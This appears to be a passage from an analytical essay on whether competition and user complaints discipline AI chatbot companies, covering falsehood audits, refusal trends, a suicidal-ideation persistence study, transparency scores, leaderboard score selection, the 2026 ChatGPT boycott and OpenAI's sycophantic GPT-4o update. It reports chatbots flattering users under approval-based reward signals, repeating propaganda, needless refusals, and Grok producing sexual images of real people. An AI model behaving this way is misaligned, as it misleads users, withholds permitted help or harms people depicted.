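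### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

A chatbot can also admit a limitation by declining to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false stories in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 but answered every prompt in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts where they repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%.

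NewsGuard picks ten false claims and writes three prompts about each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Testing ten chatbots produces 300 answers.

The doubling made the headlines, but the chatbots also corrected falsehoods more often. Subtracting refusals and repeated falsehoods from the total shows that corrections rose from 51% of answers in 2024 to 65% in 2025. As refusals disappeared, the share of answers repeating falsehoods rose by 17 percentage points and the share correcting them rose by 14. In a press release on the findings, NewsGuard (2025) also reported that a broader failure rate, which counts both refusals and repeated falsehoods, fell from 49% to 35%.

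Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a falsehood is than no answer. Kalai's scoring rule accounts for this by deducting points for wrong answers. For example, a correction could earn 1 point, no answer could earn 0 and a repeated falsehood could lose L points.

1. Per 100 prompts, the chatbots of August 2024 score 51 − 18L.
2. Those of August 2025 score 65 − 35L.
3. The newer chatbots do better only if 14 is more than 17L, which means that L must be below about 0.82.

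If a repeated falsehood does as much harm as a correction does good, the older chatbots score higher, 33 points to 30.

Results vary too much from month to month to support precise claims about a trend. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives the June 2025 results, and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) gives the July results.

| Month | Repeated the falsehood | Gave no answer | Corrected it |
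|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If NewsGuard's anniversary comparison had used July 2025 instead of August, the rate of repeated falsehoods would have risen by only two percentage points, and the rate of corrections by 24. NewsGuard suggests that July had fewer fast-moving stories, so reliable fact-checks had time to appear. It also tested 11 chatbots in June and July, but ten in August. In January 2026, the rate of repeated falsehoods was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The fall in refusals is more certain, because the rates in June, July and August 2025 were all far below the rate in August 2024.

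NewsGuard's main explanation is web search. A chatbot that can search has less reason to decline questions about recent news, but it may find propaganda. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that companies changed their chatbots to respond to more prompts, and that this change and web search both made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions.

Competition probably encouraged both changes, given how much users dislike refusals. But adding search improves the product, so even a monopolist might have done it. Competition also can't explain why some chatbots repeated far fewer falsehoods than others in the same market. The Decoder reports that Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers in August 2025 and Gemini in about 17%. Perplexity had corrected every false claim a year earlier but repeated almost half in August 2025. It already searched the web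 in 2024, so adding search can't explain its decline, though more propaganda on the web might. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three answers.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest here too. It sells data that AI companies can use to make their chatbots more accurate.

### A better result in 2026

A later test was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. In July 2026, NewsGuard asked the six most used chatbots in the United States two questions about each story. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehoods about three quarters of the time.

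NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed to correct the falsehood most of the time.

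NPR left out the malicious prompts, which could account for the whole difference between 35% and 25%, so the two tests don't show that falsehoods fell over the year. If chatbots repeated falsehoods in reply to 20% of neutral questions, 30% of leading ones and 55% of malicious ones, the same chatbots would average 35% with all three types and 25% without the malicious ones.

NPR's test also used fewer chatbots and only state propaganda. Some of the stories were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers more time to examine them. NPR put muddled answers in a separate category and did not count them as corrections.

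A test's prompts affect whether it measures harm to users or to other people. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the neutral prompts represent innocent users, while the malicious ones represent people who want to spread propaganda. Malicious requests mostly harm people other than the user, as with Tay, so the risk of losing users gives a company more reason to fix the errors found in NPR's test than to resist such requests.

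Some chatbots in NPR's test admitted doubt where readers would not notice it. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot treated the story as a real magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A count of disclosures would include this warning, but many readers would never reach it.

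NPR's reporting also led to some corrections. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR showed the company, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. The prospect of bad press led Microsoft to replace false answers with no answer, the reverse of the change in NewsGuard's audits. Google also said that such queries are rare, and correcting the answers a journalist found does little to fix the others.

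### Old and new versions of the same chatbot

Comparing successive versions of one chatbot avoids some of these problems, because the questions and the company stay the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to copy out Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had announced it would. But refusal rates in the study were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%.

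Refusing to repeat the text seldom protects anyone, since it came from an encyclopedia. The change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 therefore looks more like a correction of needless refusals than a lost safeguard. Politics may have contributed to the change. In February 2025, shortly after the United States changed presidents, OpenAI announced that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom".

Some changes made the models refuse more. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues can't say what caused the changes, but fear of controversy or lawsuits is a more natural explanation than competition for users.

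For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history, to see whether the chatbot would raise the matter again.

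Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, and did so in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations. They differed in how long they kept recommending it when users refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions in the study, the newer version refused fewer times on average before giving up. The average for Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 refusals to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes sent a blank reply. Without those conversations, it fell from 10.00 to 9.75. The averages for OpenAI's two lines, Sol and Luna, fell by about half. Both Claude lines started close to zero and fell slightly further. The table shows how other measures changed.

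| Product line | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies urging outside help after a refusal | Replies admitting the chatbot's limits after a refusal | Conversations returning to the recommendation after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, 3.7 to 3.8 | 99.3% to 89.3% | 99.9% to 99.6% | 90.2% to 93.9% | 99.3% to 96.7% |
| GPT Sol, 5.6 to 6 | 54.7% to 26.0% | 89.5% to 82.6% | 26.4% to 13.7% | 78.7% to 82.7% |
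| GPT Luna, 5.6 to 6 | 66.0% to 20.7% | 94.5% to 78.1% | 40.4% to 21.6% | 89.3% to 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet, 5 to 5.5 | 0% to 0% | 20.4% to 12.2% | 24.4% to 12.8% | 36.7% to 35.3% |
| Claude Opus, 5 to 5.5 | 0% to 0% | 13.0% to 2.6% | 13.0% to 1.3% | 58.7% to 76.0% |

The chatbots that dropped the recommendation soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, and most chatbots offered to keep talking in at least four fifths of their replies. Competition for engagement could explain this, but the user in the script keeps asking for support and more conversation, so training a chatbot on users' approval might well produce the same behaviour.

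But more persistence doesn't always make a chatbot safer, because someone who hears about the same crisis line ten times may stop talking. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies after a refusal, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time. Four of the five newer versions asked about safety more often than their predecessors, and the fifth was almost unchanged. Companies may have been responding to criticism that chatbots recite hotline numbers instead of listening, but Nepal and colleagues say their data can't show the reason. They also don't know how persistent a chatbot should be.

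I would put more weight on the contrast between the first reply and the later ones.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Earlier safety tests had mostly scored single replies. The chatbots behaved almost identically in the reply that lawmakers and testers examine, but very differently just after it. Outside pressure may lead companies to build safeguards that cover only what laws and tests check.

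### What companies publish about their models

Companies also decide how much to tell the public about how they build and test their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on this disclosure out of 100. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. A company earns one point for each indicator it meets, such as disclosing where its training data came from or how much energy it used.

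*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy and scored a different set of companies.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added four companies that year, DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly eight points of the 17-point fall.

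Of the nine companies that took part in both years, seven scored lower in 2025 and two, IBM and Writer, scored higher. The median change was a loss of about six points, which the harder indicators could explain. They less easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 when Amazon, scored on the same indicators, lost only two.

Some companies published less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it didn't. These cases don't depend on how the researchers set the indicators.

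Fewer companies also agreed to submit reports for the index, with 74% of those the researchers contacted agreeing in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Much of the earlier improvement in scores came from these reports, in which companies made information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect less cooperation with the researchers.

Competition could make a company secretive about its methods, since rivals can copy them. But IBM also has rivals, and it scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the theory that large business customers, unlike the public, can push sellers to disclose. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressure.

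Lawsuits may have made companies more secretive. Training data is among the subjects they disclose least about, and a company that lists its sources helps any author who wants to sue it. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The easiest way for a company to protect itself may be to disclose less, whereas the backlash claim assumes that the threat of legal costs makes companies more careful.

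The index also gives little evidence of whether companies hide their chatbots' flaws from users, since many of its indicators concern data, labour and energy. Companies tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them.

### Choosing which scores to show

A company can publish accurate test scores and still mislead people if it runs many tests and shows only the best result. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in "The Leaderboard Illusion" that this was happening in Chatbot Arena's ranking. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

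Luck alone can make the best of many scores look impressive. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage. New votes after release would gradually correct the error, but only after the launch publicity.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper, saying that any developer could submit models for testing and that private tests help companies find the version people like best. If the versions really differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and its higher score is partly deserved. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

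LMArena had already revised its policies after users complained about the launch of Llama 4. Meta had advertised the high rank of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wasn't the model it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

Competition explains this case better than it explains the missing disclaimers or the lower transparency scores, because a company without competitors would have no ranking to climb. But the ranking measures which replies people prefer, so the private tests hid how a model compares with its rivals rather than a known danger. The complaints also came from developers and researchers who could run the released model themselves and see that it behaved differently.

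## Whether dissatisfied users leave

The fullest test so far of whether angry users abandon a chatbot began on February 27, 2026. The Trump administration ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, but calls to delete ChatGPT spread on social media.

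*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. Its downloads fell 13%, while Claude's rose 51%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, up from 124th a month earlier.

On Monday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI amended the agreement within days, before it could know whether the people who had left would stay away. The amendment is therefore better evidence that OpenAI feared a backlash than that the backlash had done it much harm.

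The protesters objected to a contract rather than to how well the chatbot worked. ChatGPT's performance did not change between Friday and Saturday, and Claude, which users could switch to, also hallucinates. People may be much slower to leave over a bad answer about a medicine, which they might not notice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended his position in the dispute partly by saying that leading AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. This was an unusual disclosure of a limitation in his own product, and its downloads rose. But consumers weren't using the product for weapons, and every rival had the same limitation. The Pentagon, the one customer to whom the limitation mattered, switched to competitors.

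### What a 295% rise conceals

Lee doesn't say how many Americans uninstall ChatGPT on a normal day, so the 295% rise doesn't show how many people uninstalled it. The rise would bring the day's total to 39,500 if the normal number is 10,000, or to 395,000 if it is 100,000.

ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14% on Friday, so Saturday's fall left them only about 1% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads had risen 37% on Friday, at least partly before OpenAI announced its deal, so some of Claude's new users were probably attracted by Anthropic's refusal rather than angry with OpenAI.

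Lee contrasts the 295% rise in uninstalls with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days, which isn't a very useful baseline. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have increased thirteenfold in a month. They probably went up and down instead. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of a third leaves the total unchanged, but the two changes average to a rise of about 8%.

Comparisons over longer periods are more informative. From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, so those four days produced as many extra uninstalls as the app normally gets in eight days. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a later Sensor Tower summary, put the peak in the week of March 9 to 15, again at about three times the average, so the protest lasted well beyond the first weekend.

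Use of ChatGPT fell much less. The number of Americans using the app dropped 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Lee dates that comparison to a Monday, so the 2% may include an ordinary weekend dip. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription or stop people from using ChatGPT in a browser.

Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compares the QuitGPT boycott with OpenAI's size. The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, equal to less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The article estimates that if 10 million people left, 5% of them subscribers, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its target revenue. The protesters may have been keener users than average, but even if half of the 10 million had been paying $20 a month, the loss would have been about 4%.

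### The months after the boycott

The web analytics company Statcounter counts how often people click from a chatbot to another website. Its *Google Gemini overtakes Perplexity* (2026) reports that Claude's share of these referrals rose from 1.37% in February to 2.91% in March. The share peaked at 3.6% in mid-March and fell to 2.49% a week later. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reports that Claude's share fell to 2.66% in April, still nearly three times its January level. ChatGPT lost another 1.3 percentage points that month, while Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot gained.

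Visits to Claude's own website kept rising. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, reports 290 million visits in February, 614 million in March and 824 million in April. The two measures can move in different directions because a programmer who asks Claude for code, for example, has little reason to click on a link.

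ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell below 50% for the first time in March, according to Huang, and was down to 46.4% by May, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. Yet its app passed one billion monthly users in May. The share is ChatGPT's users divided by a total that counts each person once for every chatbot they use. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Claude as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67% without anyone leaving.

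By autumn, ChatGPT had recovered some or all of its lost share on two measures but not on a third. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* reports the figures for daily app users, which come from the analytics firm Apptopia. The September referral figures come from SeoProfy, a marketing company that cites Statcounter.

| Share of | Chatbot | January 2026 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
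|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT | 64.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% (October) |
| | Gemini | 23.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% (October) |
| | Claude | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% (October) |
| Clicks from chatbots to other sites | ChatGPT | 80.5% | 76.9% | 80.5% (September) |
| | Gemini | 7.2% | 9.0% | 10.9% (September) |
| Daily users of chatbot apps | ChatGPT | 41.8% | no figure | 30.7% (September) |
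| | Claude | 1.4% | no figure | 14.9% (September) |

Claude also gained on ChatGPT among paying customers. Early in 2026 ChatGPT had eight times as many US subscribers as Claude, according to the investment firm a16z. By October it had about three times as many, according to a16z research reported in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*.

### How much of this was the boycott

ChatGPT had been losing share long before the Pentagon agreement. By Sensor Tower's count, its share of users fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% in December 2025, or about one point a month. At that rate it would have reached 47.6% in May 2026, only slightly above the actual 46.4%.

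OpenAI was already worried before the boycott. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025 and told employees to concentrate on the main products. OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, two months before the boycott, but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

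Before the boycott, Gemini's share of web visits grew the most. It rose by 9.3 percentage points between October 2025 and January 2026, while ChatGPT's fell by 8.6 and Claude's didn't change. Google had built Gemini into its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android phones, so many people came across it without looking for a new chatbot. Google had also improved Gemini with a new model and a popular image generator.

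From January to April, ChatGPT lost another 9.8 points of share. This time Claude gained 5.9 and Gemini 4.1. I think this change in who gained is the best sign that the boycott mattered, since ChatGPT was losing share anyway.

The boycott doesn't explain all of Claude's growth. AIgazine, citing Similarweb data, reported that Claude's monthly app users rose 43% in February, and the boycott began only at the very end of that month. Visits to Claude's website rose 24% in October, after Anthropic released three new models. ChatGPT also benefited from new products, regaining momentum after several launches in July.

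Many of the people who tried Claude kept using ChatGPT. Big Technology reports that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month. Claude's monthly US downloads grew by 6.75 million between January and March, while those of all AI apps grew by 6.46 million, so the other apps' monthly downloads fell by only about 290,000.

It is less clear how many of the newcomers stayed. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six-month retention of new users on Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%, which still means that more than half had gone. In a separate panel of US customers, Claude cancellations rose in July and August.

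### When the chatbot itself fails

Users don't seem to punish product failures the way they punished the Pentagon agreement. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexual images of real people, including minors, on request. Yet its daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, according to Apptopia figures reported by VKTR. Its share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%.

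January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, according to AIgazine, though the scandal may also have advertised it to people who wanted such images. Either way, too few users left to stop the growth. This is what we would expect from the condition for customer discipline when the victims are people other than the users.

Grok's usage did decline later. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reports that downloads had dropped nearly 60% since January. If downloads had first doubled, that drop would leave them about 20% below where they started. Visits to Grok's website peaked at 326 million in March, two months after the scandal broke, and fell to 204 million by October.

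Visits to Grok fell 27% between April and October, which could be a delayed backlash. But visits fell more for two other small chatbots, Copilot (39%) and Perplexity (43%). A simpler explanation for all three declines is that users moved to the three largest chatbots.

Usage figures show little sign that ChatGPT's own failures drove users away. OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users at the end of April 2025, and ChatGPT's share of referrals fell by 4.4 percentage points in May. But Copilot's share jumped from 0.23% to 5.18% in the same month, which looks more like the result of a change at Microsoft than of users leaving ChatGPT over the flattery. ChatGPT's share of web visits was higher that May than in February. Its visits reached a record in October 2025, two months after users protested against the withdrawal of GPT-4o itself.

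There are no usable data for many other failures. Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica before users had time to leave. Someone annoyed by a false AI summary in Google's results may keep using the search engine for its links, so traffic wouldn't reveal the annoyance. Momentic leaves out Meta AI because people use it inside Meta's other apps. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, including the boycott's first month, and breaks down ChatGPT's growth by age and country, but doesn't include figures on people who left.

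### What makes leaving easy or hard

Leaving a chatbot is usually easy. In August 2026 only 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so most users have nothing to cancel and can try a rival for free. But losing free users also hurts a company less than losing subscribers.

Apptopia (2026) found that about one in five users had at least two chatbot apps. These people can leave gradually by using a rival for the questions their usual chatbot answers badly. The company then sees somewhat shorter visits rather than a cancellation.

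Saved history makes leaving harder, because a chatbot with a record of someone's job, family and earlier questions is more useful to them than one that starts from nothing. Rivals can make switching easier. Anthropic released a feature for importing memories shortly before Lee's report, and it may have helped people switch during the boycott.

Employers usually choose which chatbot their staff use at work. Businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. An employee who dislikes the Pentagon agreement can delete ChatGPT from a phone but can't cancel the company's contract. But one dissatisfied business can take thousands of users with it if it leaves, and it can test a rival's product before deciding.

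### Why people choose a chatbot

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online communities interested in technology. Respondents rated how important each of nine reasons had been in their choice of chatbot. ChatGPT users rated its design highest, while Claude users rated its suitability for work highest, closely followed by the quality of its answers. DeepSeek users mostly cited recommendations. Among the 26 Grok users, the top reason was its policy on censorship and content, which suggests that some people choose a chatbot because it has fewer safeguards.

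The nine reasons didn't include safety, privacy or approval of the company, so we can't tell from the survey how much these mattered. When Awan and colleagues asked people to describe their biggest frustration in their own words, 22% mentioned hallucination and 15% mentioned censorship or needless refusals. Only 3% mentioned sycophancy, which fits the experiments in which people mistook flattery for fairness.

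Frustrated users don't necessarily leave. Hallucination was the most common complaint, but it is the kind of defect Hirschman described, one that competing products share, so switching wouldn't fix it. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek was almost identical, at about 3.8 out of 5.

Habit may also keep people using the first chatbot they tried. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Habit may not explain the whole gap, because people who started with ChatGPT and came to dislike it may have stopped using it before the survey.

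Price appears to be a stronger reason to leave. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price rise, 20% said they would switch to a competitor and another 14% said they would stop using AI tools. These are only stated intentions, but every subscriber notices a price rise.

In this survey, 82% of respondents had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, but Big Technology, citing Apptopia data, reports that more than 80% of users actively use just one. The survey's respondents were enthusiasts, and its figure includes chatbots they tried only briefly, so Apptopia's figure is probably the better guide to the general public.

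### Disapproving of AI while using it

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Meanwhile, more than a billion people worldwide use AI, as DataReportal's *Digital 2026* had already reported a year earlier.

The people who use AI and the people who think it is developing too fast may partly be different people. a16z's research found that nearly half of US consumers use AI. If exactly half of US adults did, at least 14% of adults would both use AI and think it is developing too fast. The overlap could be much larger, but neither survey measured it.

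Someone can worry about AI and still use it without being a hypocrite. A student concerned about where AI will be in ten years may still want help with an essay tonight. A student who gave up the chatbot would lose that help, do almost nothing to slow AI down, and perhaps fall behind classmates who kept using it.

Switching companies doesn't help people who think AI is developing too fast either, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all come from companies racing to build more capable models. Switching moves their business to a competitor without reducing the industry's total. The Pentagon agreement was different because one company had publicly refused what another appeared to accept, and users who preferred the refusal could switch to that company's good free product.

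Disapproval could still lead customers to switch if a rival credibly offered what they wanted, such as a promise to develop AI more slowly. Without such a rival, people who dislike the whole industry have more reason to push for change than to leave, for example by voting for stricter laws or opposing a local data centre. They can do either while still using ChatGPT every day.

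## Products changed after user complaints

Few users leave over a chatbot's flaws, but companies have changed or withdrawn AI products within days of a public outcry. These cases are easier to compare by asking whether ordinary people could see the flaw, who complained, how easily the company could reverse its decision, how long the reversal took, and whether the product came back.

### Three early cases

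Anyone on Twitter could see what was wrong with Microsoft's Tay, and Microsoft lost little by withdrawing it because it was an experiment. Meta's Galactica made up research and described it convincingly, a flaw that took more expertise to spot. After scientists noticed it, Meta withdrew the public demonstration, which had been up for three days, and neither Galactica nor Tay returned permanently.

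Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, but in 2023 it kept Bing's chatbot and shortened its conversations, which Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* described as a way to stop customers from defeating its safeguards. Microsoft had just declared a race with Google, so withdrawing the chatbot would have hurt the company far more than withdrawing Tay had. Even rare failures can embarrass a company if users share screenshots of them. The same article reports that Snapchat was adjusting its chatbot, My AI, six weeks after release, although Snapchat put the share of unwanted replies at only 0.01%.

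### How a flattering update got through

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised almost anything users proposed. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That account is unusually detailed, but it is a company's explanation of its own mistake. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), provides a partial check, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

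OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give replies that score highly. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest, even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. It thinks the main signal had been limiting flattery, and that several changes weakened that signal when combined, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

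OpenAI then tested the update in four ways:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding, as well as the model's behaviour in conversation. The results generally looked good.
- Expert staff talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
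- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave its users' approval more weight than its experts' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard against the chatbot's flaw because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

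The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI released a product with a flaw its staff had already identified, much as Google did with Bard.

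Four employees also said that users of the new version were more likely to return each day. This daily return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI, which needed to turn ChatGPT into a lucrative business and faced added pressure from its rivalry with Google.

### The withdrawal and the promises

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

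Users complained about ChatGPT's flattery even though the experiments on sycophancy found that people often fail to notice flattery. In this case the flattery was extreme, which made it easier to notice, and sharing examples probably helped too. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may believe it, but is less likely to after seeing ChatGPT praise soggy cereal.

OpenAI could withdraw the update easily because it had the previous version ready. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a flattering chatbot. The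 Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though that count doesn't show how many the March version caused.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems such as hallucination, deception or a bad personality block a release, even if users liked the new version. The company said it would also give more weight to expert testers' opinions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

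OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. Its *Model release notes* announce small changes, such as a February 2026 update to the style of GPT-5.2's answers. According to its *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

Tests for emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, took longer. OpenAI said in May that it was researching the problem but had not made such tests part of its release process. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published with a later update, shows that the company was only then adding emotional reliance to its standard tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the GPT-5 version of August 15 scored 0.507 out of 1 for emotional reliance, and the version of October 3 scored 0.976. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent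 ordinary use, but GPT-5 had still reached the public with a serious weakness that the standard tests didn't yet cover.

It is harder to check whether an expert's doubts would now stop a release, because release notes don't list updates that never came out. The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

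### The protest over GPT-4o

Some users had disliked that safer version from the start. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and announced the retirement of GPT-4o and seven other models. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that existing conversations switched to the nearest equivalent.

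GPT-5 was meant partly to spare users a confusing menu of models, but many people wanted to keep the menu. They found GPT-5's answers short and cold, or said it disrupted their work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that technical problems with the launch had also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman put it.

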